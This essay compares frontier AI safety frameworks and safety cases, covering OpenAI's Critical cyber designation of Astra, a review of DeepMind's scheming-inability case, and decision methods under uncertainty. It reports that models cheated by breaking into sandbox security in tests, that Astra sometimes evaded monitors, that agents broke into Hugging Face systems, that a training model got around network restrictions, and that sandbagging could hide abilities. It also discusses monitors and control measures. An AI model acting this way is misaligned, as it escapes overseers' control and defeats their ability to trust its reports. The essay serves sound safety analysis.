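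Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than abilities. One example is large-scale casualties after an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software. For each outcome, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it and asks how much a model would contribute to them.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 |
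| What the threshold measures | What the model can do | What the model can do | How much the model contributes to a disaster scenario |
| Levels that trigger action | High, Critical | Tracked, Critical | High, Critical |
| Areas covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment (as of version 3.0) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |

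Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and Critical if continuing to develop it could do so. A model is also Critical if its release could enable a scenario that would otherwise be out of reach and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned setting. The same model could therefore be Critical if Meta planned to publish its weights, but only High if Meta planned to offer it as a monitored service. OpenAI would give the model the same level in both cases and account for the difference when choosing safeguards.

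The companies also divide the decision differently. OpenAI separates the people who advise from the person who decides. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either can approve the release after reviewers examine the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (2025).

OpenAI and Meta differ most in what they do when safeguards are missing. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to METR, Meta promised in its previous framework to stop development if a model reached the critical level and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The current version allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", with safeguards that Meta has tested. The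 older promise was easier for an outsider to check, because anyone inside the company could see whether work had stopped.

### Accepting risk under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define tiers for each severe risk and, as a separate step, use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the passage that METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though companies may add risk estimates or evidence about how a model tends to behave. Companies choose where to set the tiers, but at least one must be higher than the model has reached.

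For this step, OpenAI says it compares a model's test results with the tiers, adds a safety margin, and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it accepts the risk, it must write down why and list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It can then use those conditions to judge when to reopen the decision.

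OpenAI (2026), published in May, described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach. That summer, OpenAI had to apply the framework's highest level for the first time.

### The Astra decision

Astra was then an unreleased OpenAI model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

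On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before from internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20%.

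On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and discovered two unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

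Under the written rule, meeting either condition was enough to make a model Critical, and a Critical model needed safeguards during development as well as before release. The rule left open whether Astra met either condition. OpenAI's announcement describes striking results on a small number of systems, while the definition requires success on "many" and at every level of severity. OpenAI had to judge whether the results would generalise, and it chose the more cautious answer. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have used the same wording to argue that its model was still some way short of the threshold.

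The order to halt development was harder to apply. Version 2 of the framework contains no safeguard standard for Critical models. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

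OpenAI paused some of Astra's training but continued other work under stricter controls. Whether it followed its own rule depends partly on when Astra counts as having become Critical. If that happened on 1 September, OpenAI had by then tightened its controls and could describe what they were meant to achieve. If it happened on 7 August, the rule required a halt to further development, and OpenAI halted only part of it. OpenAI's practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule this out, which supports the August date.

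### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to cover two dangers: people using the model for attacks, and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. To counter misuse, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. To counter unauthorised actions, it trained the model to stay within its permissions and added monitors that can stop a task.

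OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the phrase its framework uses as the condition for release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the current version, promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists evidence to consider, such as how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work and what other companies have released, but it doesn't say how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

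In tests that used tricks to get around the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcements of the designation and release what refusal rate it had required.

Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker makes and what other safeguards are in place. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals. The chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If a second safeguard independently stops 90% of the requests that get through, that chance falls to about 8%. These figures show why a refusal rate alone can't establish that the risk is small. They aren't forecasts for Astra, because real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a trick that works can reuse it.

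The evidence on unauthorised actions was mixed. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor. Its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore had to weigh better behaviour against a reduced ability to detect bad behaviour, and its framework gives no rule for doing so.

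The company released Astra on 3 September with restricted cyber abilities. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits. A small group of testers got access to more advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

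Restricting access was a sensible response to the test results because it kept the most dangerous abilities from most users while letting some defenders benefit from them. Yet the decision shows a weakness in how OpenAI had applied its if-then commitment. It had fixed the "if" years earlier, but it publicly described the safeguards a Critical model needs only on 1 September, in the same post in which it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. The part of the rule meant to prevent wishful thinking was therefore missing when the company had most reason to want a particular answer.

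### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Critics object that what a model can do is a poor guide to the harm it will cause. Harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of those users want to attack someone, and how well their targets can defend themselves. A weaker model that anyone can download may do more damage than a stronger one that a company monitors closely.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage. The financial limits differ by a factor of at least a hundred, but both documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber ability in almost the same words, so that level can't be a precise measure of either risk.

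A threshold can also be tied to the wrong ability. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers models that automate attacks or the discovery of flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI may greatly strengthen human attackers before it can automate their work.

Supporters can reply that crossing a capability threshold starts an investigation but doesn't decide the outcome. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but can't yet observe how attackers will respond to it. It makes sense to take precautions based on these early tests, then consider users, defences and safeguards before deciding whether to release the model. Koessler and colleagues' advice on risk thresholds is consistent with this approach.

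The reply works well for an alarm, which can be useful even if it sometimes goes off without good reason, but less well for the decision that follows. After Astra set off the alarm, OpenAI still had to judge how much harm its safeguards would prevent, which required an estimate of risk, whether or not anyone put a number on it.

Basing thresholds more directly on harm doesn't avoid the difficulty. Meta argues that the disasters worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of AI models, so a framework based on them should last longer. But to find out whether a model would contribute to a disaster, Meta still has to test its abilities, such as whether it can find software flaws that would take human experts a month to find. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, defines one level for weapons of mass destruction by the "expected harm" that a model would add.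 Calculating expected harm requires estimating a probability, which fixed thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that are easier to measure but less directly tied to harm. On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers to share a set of capability limits and to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure who could misuse a model. For the first limit, OpenAI suggested judging safeguards mainly by whether people can still monitor the model, since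 monitoring had become harder with Astra.

Models can also improve past the highest existing threshold. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the list of cyber tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework has a level above Critical. The EU code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI would need to add a new one for Astra. Until it does, every model at least as capable will cross the same threshold, and the decision will depend entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

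## Requiring an argument that the system is safe enough

A developer that relies on capability thresholds can usually release a model without extra safeguards unless a test shows that it has become dangerous. A dangerous model can therefore be released because the test was weak or nobody thought to run one. Requiring a safety case reverses this default: whoever wants to deploy a system must first produce a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

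This burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose nobody at the insurer has checked how its claims agent handles claims written in Turkish. Under a threshold rule, the insurer deploys the agent because it has failed no test. If the insurer requires a safety case, the manager who proposes the roll-out has to argue that the agent handles those claims well enough, and she has no evidence for that. She can test the agent on Turkish claims or limit it to claims in German.

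Requiring an argument that the system is safe enough makes false rejections more common. A small firm with a sound agent but little money for testing may have to leave it unused. How often that happens depends on what counts as "safe enough". Buhl, Sett and colleagues take it to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, but someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

A safety case also writes down the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, so other people can criticize it. For Astra, a safety case would have had to set out every step from the model's refusal rate to OpenAI's verdict that the safeguards were sufficient. Critics could then have challenged the weakest step, whereas people who see only the score and the verdict can do little more than say they aren't convinced.

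### From nuclear plants to software

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The aerospace and defence industries also adopted them, and carmakers, hospitals and the people responsible for high-rise buildings did so later. Buhl, Sett and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which wanted a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

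Regulators in these industries used safety cases as an alternative to detailed rule books. The regulator sets a goal rather than specifying, for example, which valves a plant must fit, and the operator argues that the plant, with its own design and staff, meets that goal. This approach suits technology that varies from site to site or changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules, and AI does both. Engineers in these industries start the safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

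### A small case for the claims agent

The insurer's manager wants to deploy the agent fully. Her safety case fits in a table:

| Part | What the manager writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the agent has a hidden systematic fault is below 8.3% |
| Context | The current version of the agent, handling small claims in German for the next 12 months; a "fault" means the same misreading in more than 500 claims within a year |
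| Argument | The agent passed a test that catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones; a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 15% to 3.8%; the old claims in the test resemble the claims the agent will handle |
| Evidence | Results on old claims with known correct outcomes; records of how often the test caught faults that engineers had planted on purpose |

Above 8.3%, a limited trial has a higher expected value than full deployment. The manager's promise applies only to the stated context, so she has to make the case again if the insurer later moves the agent to motor claims or the vendor updates the model.

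People who report test results often leave out the argument. A pass on old claims shows only how the system handled those claims, so the manager needs the last step of her argument to make the result a reason for confidence about new ones.

In a larger case, the writer splits the main claim into smaller ones, perhaps about accuracy, fraud and privacy, each with its own argument and evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that breaks a claim into parts, and circles hold evidence. Another format, Claims Arguments Evidence, is named for its three main parts. In either format, a reviewer can quickly find a claim with nothing underneath it.

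A colleague reads the manager's case and remembers that in January the insurer rewrote the water-damage clause in its most common policy. Every claim in the test predates that change. The colleague has found a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the case.

Suppose half of all faulty agents misread only the new clause. They look sound on old claims, so 90% of them pass the test. Of 1,000 agents like this one, about 83 faulty ones would pass instead of 30, and an agent that passed would have a 9.7% chance of being faulty instead of 3.8%. That is above 8.3%, so the manager's claim fails. On these figures, full deployment would still earn about 0.1 million euros a year on average, but the trial would earn about 0.6 million.

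The colleague has shown that a pass is weaker evidence than the manager thought, but not that the agent misreads anything. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. Many wrongly refused water-damage claims would be a rebutting defeater, because they would be direct evidence against the manager's conclusion. The manager can answer the doubt by testing the agent on claims under the new wording. She could also narrow her conclusion to exclude water-damage claims and send all of those to human staff. If she does neither and still wants to go ahead, she should record the doubt and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

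Clymer et al. (2024) sorted the possible arguments that an advanced AI system is safe enough into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This argument from inability let DeepMind avoid the harder task of proving that the model's goals were good.

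DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities and so could not cause severe harm this way.

DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing the model with its employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of the model's behaviour.

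*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this case and what they found. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create, which says that a case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. They had little contact with the developer, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

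Each reviewer first read the case alone, to keep the group from settling on one view too early. Together they then worked out how a model in use inside Google could cause severe harm and compared their findings with DeepMind's premises. They looked for defeaters at every step of the argument and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against important parts of the original. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

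The reviewers had trouble with the main claim because DeepMind's case never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had described it as incidents that would "significantly harm humanity" and had left the judgement to society. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which they set as more than 1 billion dollars in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for the same phrase starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a case that succeeds under OpenAI's definition could fail under the reviewers'.

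DeepMind's case was also vague about the setting. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Maps. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included long-term memory and access to tools, both of which would change what it could do.

The reviewers' most direct criticism was of the comparison with employees. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated 2 billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over 460 million dollars. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused the disaster under ordinary oversight and without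 hiding anything, and the usual controls failed.

These examples weaken DeepMind's premise but don't refute the whole argument. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts as severe. Both were also accidents, and DeepMind could limit its premise to deliberate harm. But if an innocent mistake can get past ordinary controls, a deliberate change that looks like one might too, and making such a change would take far less stealth than the most skilled human has. Without the stealth requirement, DeepMind's case would depend entirely on Gemini's lack of situational awareness.

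That part was also weak. In the reviewers' judgement, the sources DeepMind cited show that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that a "basic" amount is the minimum needed for severe harm.

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The insurer can make the same calculation. A sound claims agent passes the test 90% of the time and a faulty one 20%, so a pass is 4.5 times as likely from a sound agent as from a faulty one. Once the rewritten clause is discovered, the pass rate for faulty agents rises to 55%, and the ratio drops to about 1.6.

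The reviewers thought such numbers would be too subjective for Gemini, so they graded the support for each claim instead. They found moderate support for two narrow claims, that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth and on its tests of situational awareness. They found only weak support for the more important claims that it lacks these abilities in actual use, because the tests covered a narrow range of behaviour and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model that could sandbag well enough would get the same scores as one that lacked the abilities.

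DeepMind listed some reasons its safety case might fail, which most developers don't do, and said the case would still hold in the near future. But it didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The case will also weaken over time, because it depends on models lacking abilities that DeepMind is working to improve. Situational awareness, for example, makes a model more useful to customers. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would make the case invalid.

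Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not establish whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research, which affects how harshly to judge it. They applied the standards of a high-stakes deployment decision, and by those standards the lack of a full hazard analysis is serious. It is forgivable in an exploratory paper, and DeepMind may have had such an analysis without publishing it. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its own structure and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They showed that DeepMind's published reasons for calling Gemini 2.5 Pro safe were too weak for a decision of that importance, but not that the model was dangerous.

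The review also gives a rough idea of how long such scrutiny takes. Its four person-months of work would have taken the same six people about three weeks full time. Just under four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release. That is enough time for one round of criticism, but it leaves very little for the developer to reply, fix the case and submit it again.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

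Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the main dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

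Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when an organisation produces a document to approve a decision it has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that safety cases for frontier models have bad "epistemic effects", and argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint is about paper safety. Their reply is persuasive only for companies that start collecting evidence before they have a launch date to meet, because a team that writes its case in the last week has a strong incentive to collect only favourable evidence.

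A company can counter this bias by assigning someone to challenge the safety case. Clymer and co-authors suggested that evaluators consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence examined the idea and rejected it. But the counter-cases that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote serve much the same purpose, and the technique comes from established guidance on assurance. An opponent with enough time and access can find faults that the people who wrote the safety case have little reason to look for.

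Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They focus on when the safety argument is developed. In much of the AI literature, a developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming, and argues that it is therefore safe to deploy. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design. They also test finished parts, for example by checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, and the aircraft itself, but the results are only part of the argument.

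On this view, a developer's safety case should begin before training. It should cover the organisation as well as technical decisions, for instance the choice of training data and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people running it. They take Hilton and co-authors to imply the opposite, that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case agree with Feakins and colleagues, and point out that aviation and nuclear regulators never accept product tests alone.

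Some of the criticism is about how safety arguments are constructed. One published template for AI claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The manager at the insurer would have made the same mistake if she had attached the agent's test results to her claim without explaining how they supported it. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, since the method became popular as an alternative to them.

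Feakins and colleagues argue that if developers drop the techniques that made safety cases work in nuclear power and aviation, they can't cite those industries' record as a reason to use safety cases. This is correct, but that record is only one reason to use them. The insurer's colleague found the problem with the water-damage clause because the manager had written down her assumptions, and that benefit doesn't depend on the nuclear industry's record.

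AI developers also cannot follow aerospace engineers in everything. An engineer knows how a metal wing weakens with use and can predict much of its behaviour from the design. Nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its training plan, so developers have to rely more on tests of the finished product. This excuses some of the difference in method, but developers still choose the data, rewards, access controls and release date, and they can be asked to justify each choice.

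### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In its guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI asks for safety documentation before training continues, which moves the safety argument earlier, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. A safety case requested only at release would have come too late in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

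The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment both inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. They deal with three kinds of safeguard:

- To shape the model's behaviour, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and fix in advance the results that would block further progress.
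- To contain the model, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains.
- To monitor it, they should keep records that nobody can alter and have a system that pauses a run automatically when it detects dangerous behaviour.

Under the guidelines that Zvi Mowshowitz outlines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all approve a run. Staff should write dissents as pre-mortems, imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. These dissents directly counter confirmation bias, provided that the three approvers have to answer them.

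Mowshowitz called the full list a good one to aim for and far ahead of current practice, but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. One reason to share his doubt is that a developer could carry out every item and still have no argument that together they reduce the risk enough. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a developer could report no incidents in a training run even though the model had been trying to escape throughout.

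By November OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, deployment to employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees or customers can use the model, containment is looser, and safety depends more on the model's behavior and the controls built into the system around it.

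Internal deployment has no launch date to force a decision, so reviews between stages can serve that purpose. But how strict a review is depends on its standard and its reviewers. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. The word "may" means the company can decide which models get this extra review.

The November post also contains the kind of detail a safety case needs. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

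A stopping time of 35 seconds is evidence, but it can't support a claim about safety without an argument. Knight Capital's faulty software, at its average rate, would send more than 50,000 stock orders in that time. The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem, since they are counted from the command to stop. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can reach and how quickly the monitors react, and a safety case would have to cover both.

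To criticise OpenAI's reasoning as thoroughly as the six reviewers criticised DeepMind's, outsiders would need the completed cases, with their definitions, assumptions and evidence. The September guidelines describe what such a case should contain, and OpenAI was then still working on a framework to turn them into fixed requirements. Some outsiders will see more. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces:

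- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a record with no known attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. This is a serious potential defeater, because OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

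Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Even so, when Apollo reports that it accepts one of the four claims, the public may not see enough of the evidence to look for defeaters.

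## Planning for several futures and releasing in steps

The manager's safety case for the claims agent still rests on the insurer's 15% estimate, and a clearer argument won't persuade a colleague who starts from a different figure. Some planners consider such disagreement normal with a new technology. They advise decision-makers to stop searching for the right probability, choose an option that works tolerably well in many futures, and make sure they can change it later.

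In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk, while a company launching a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, later used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how to value them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review from climate economics, uses the term more narrowly, for cases where nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the competing models or scenarios.

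Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. The insurer can test its agent on thousands of old claims, so it knows something about the odds. A developer about to release the most capable hacking model yet built has no record of similar releases, and its experts may disagree even on which harms to worry about.

### Scenario analysis

The oil company Shell made scenario analysis famous when its planners described a future of sharply higher oil prices shortly before the 1973 oil crisis. A planner starts by listing the driving forces, the outside developments that could most change how a decision turns out. She picks the two or three that are important and hard to predict, combines them into a few distinct futures, and works out how each option would do in each. Finally, she chooses signposts, observable events that would suggest which future is arriving, and writes down what the organisation will do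 when it sees one.

For the insurer, two important forces might be the weather and the regulator:

| Future | Full deployment | Limited trial | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year, same rules | Large savings | Small savings | No savings |
| Many storms | Fast payments, but a fault would affect far more claims | Staff handle most of the backlog | Long delays for customers |
| Regulator requires a person to review every refusal | Insurer must rehire staff quickly | Small changes | No changes |

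The trial is never the best option in this table, but it never goes badly wrong. The insurer can improve the trial with signposts. If the regulator publishes a draft rule on automated refusals, the insurer stops expanding the agent's work until the rule is final. If customers appeal against more than 5% of refusals in a month, staff take over refusals.

The British Government Office for Science used this method for AI in 2023, building five scenarios for 2030 from uncertainties such as how capable AI would become and who would control access to it. In one scenario, AI disappoints. Including that scenario is useful because a government that prepares only for rapid progress may never ask what its preparations would cost if progress stalled.

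A well-known psychological weakness of scenario analysis is that adding detail to a story makes it more convincing, even though each detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. A board that reads three vivid futures may start treating them as the only possible ones. Planners also choose which futures to include, and planners with similar backgrounds can easily leave out the one that matters.

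### Robust decision making

In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed using computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of three or four. The approach became known as robust decision making.

The analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the available options, the uncertain factors, and a model of how these interact. The analysts then run each plan through the model many times with different values for the uncertain factors. Next, they use a statistical search to look for the combinations of conditions under which a plan fails to meet its goals. The decision-makers use those results to change the plan, often by adding a step to take only if conditions worsen, and the analysts test it again.

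In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and ask what would have to happen for it to fail. The usual approach is to forecast the future and then choose a plan to suit it, so people who disagree about the forecast get stuck at the start. When Lempert and David Groves worked with a water agency in southern California, they found that its plan did badly when three things coincided: less rain, a larger than expected fall in imported water, and less rain seeping into the ground to refill the aquifer. The agency could watch for those conditions without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

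The insurer can do a small version of this by hand. In its table, a faulty agent that goes unnoticed all year costs 36 million euros, or 3 million a month. Suppose the directors can tolerate losing 6 million, and the insurer switches the agent off as soon as someone finds a fault. Full deployment is then tolerable only if staff find the fault within two months, however much a sound agent might have saved. The directors had been arguing about how likely a fault was, but the speed of detection matters too, and they can improve it, for example by having staff check a random sample of claims every month. If those checks reliably caught faults within a month, the insurer would lose at most about 3 million plus the cost of checking.

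Robust decision making still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the range for each factor and decide how much loss is tolerable, and if the model omits an important cause of failure, more runs won't reveal it. Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities without noticing. Reporting that a plan succeeds in 90% of runs means little unless the runs are about equally likely, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of assumption. A careful analyst instead reports the conditions under which the plan fails and asks how likely they would have to be before another plan became better. For the insurer's choice between full deployment and a trial, the answer is 8.3%, the same threshold that expected value gave, so the two methods are closer than their supporters sometimes suggest.

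Work applying these ideas to AI is at an early stage. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's method and a 2025 study that used it to assess British state support for nuclear programmes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face deep uncertainty and a lasting shortage of information. It recommends that they have the resources to act early and at scale, adjust quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds that suit systems whose parts interact in complex ways. These aims are sensible, but regulators would still need to know which events should make them act.

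*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to an actual decision. It simulates an organisation that gives an AI system more authority when evidence about the system improves and less when it worsens. The organisation intervened more often when the simulated AI degraded and less often when it became reliable, so it could protect itself without permanently giving up the benefits. The policy does use probabilities, which the organisation updates as evidence arrives. The test was also easier than real life, because the researchers had built the good and bad conditions themselves and knew which was which.

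### Deciding without probabilities

With some rules, the insurer can choose an option from its original table without estimating how likely a fault is. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, the insurer picks the option whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the insurer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between what it earns and what the best option would have earned in the same circumstances.

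| Option | Worst result | Regret if agent is sound | Regret if agent is faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | −36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Limited trial | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No deployment | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

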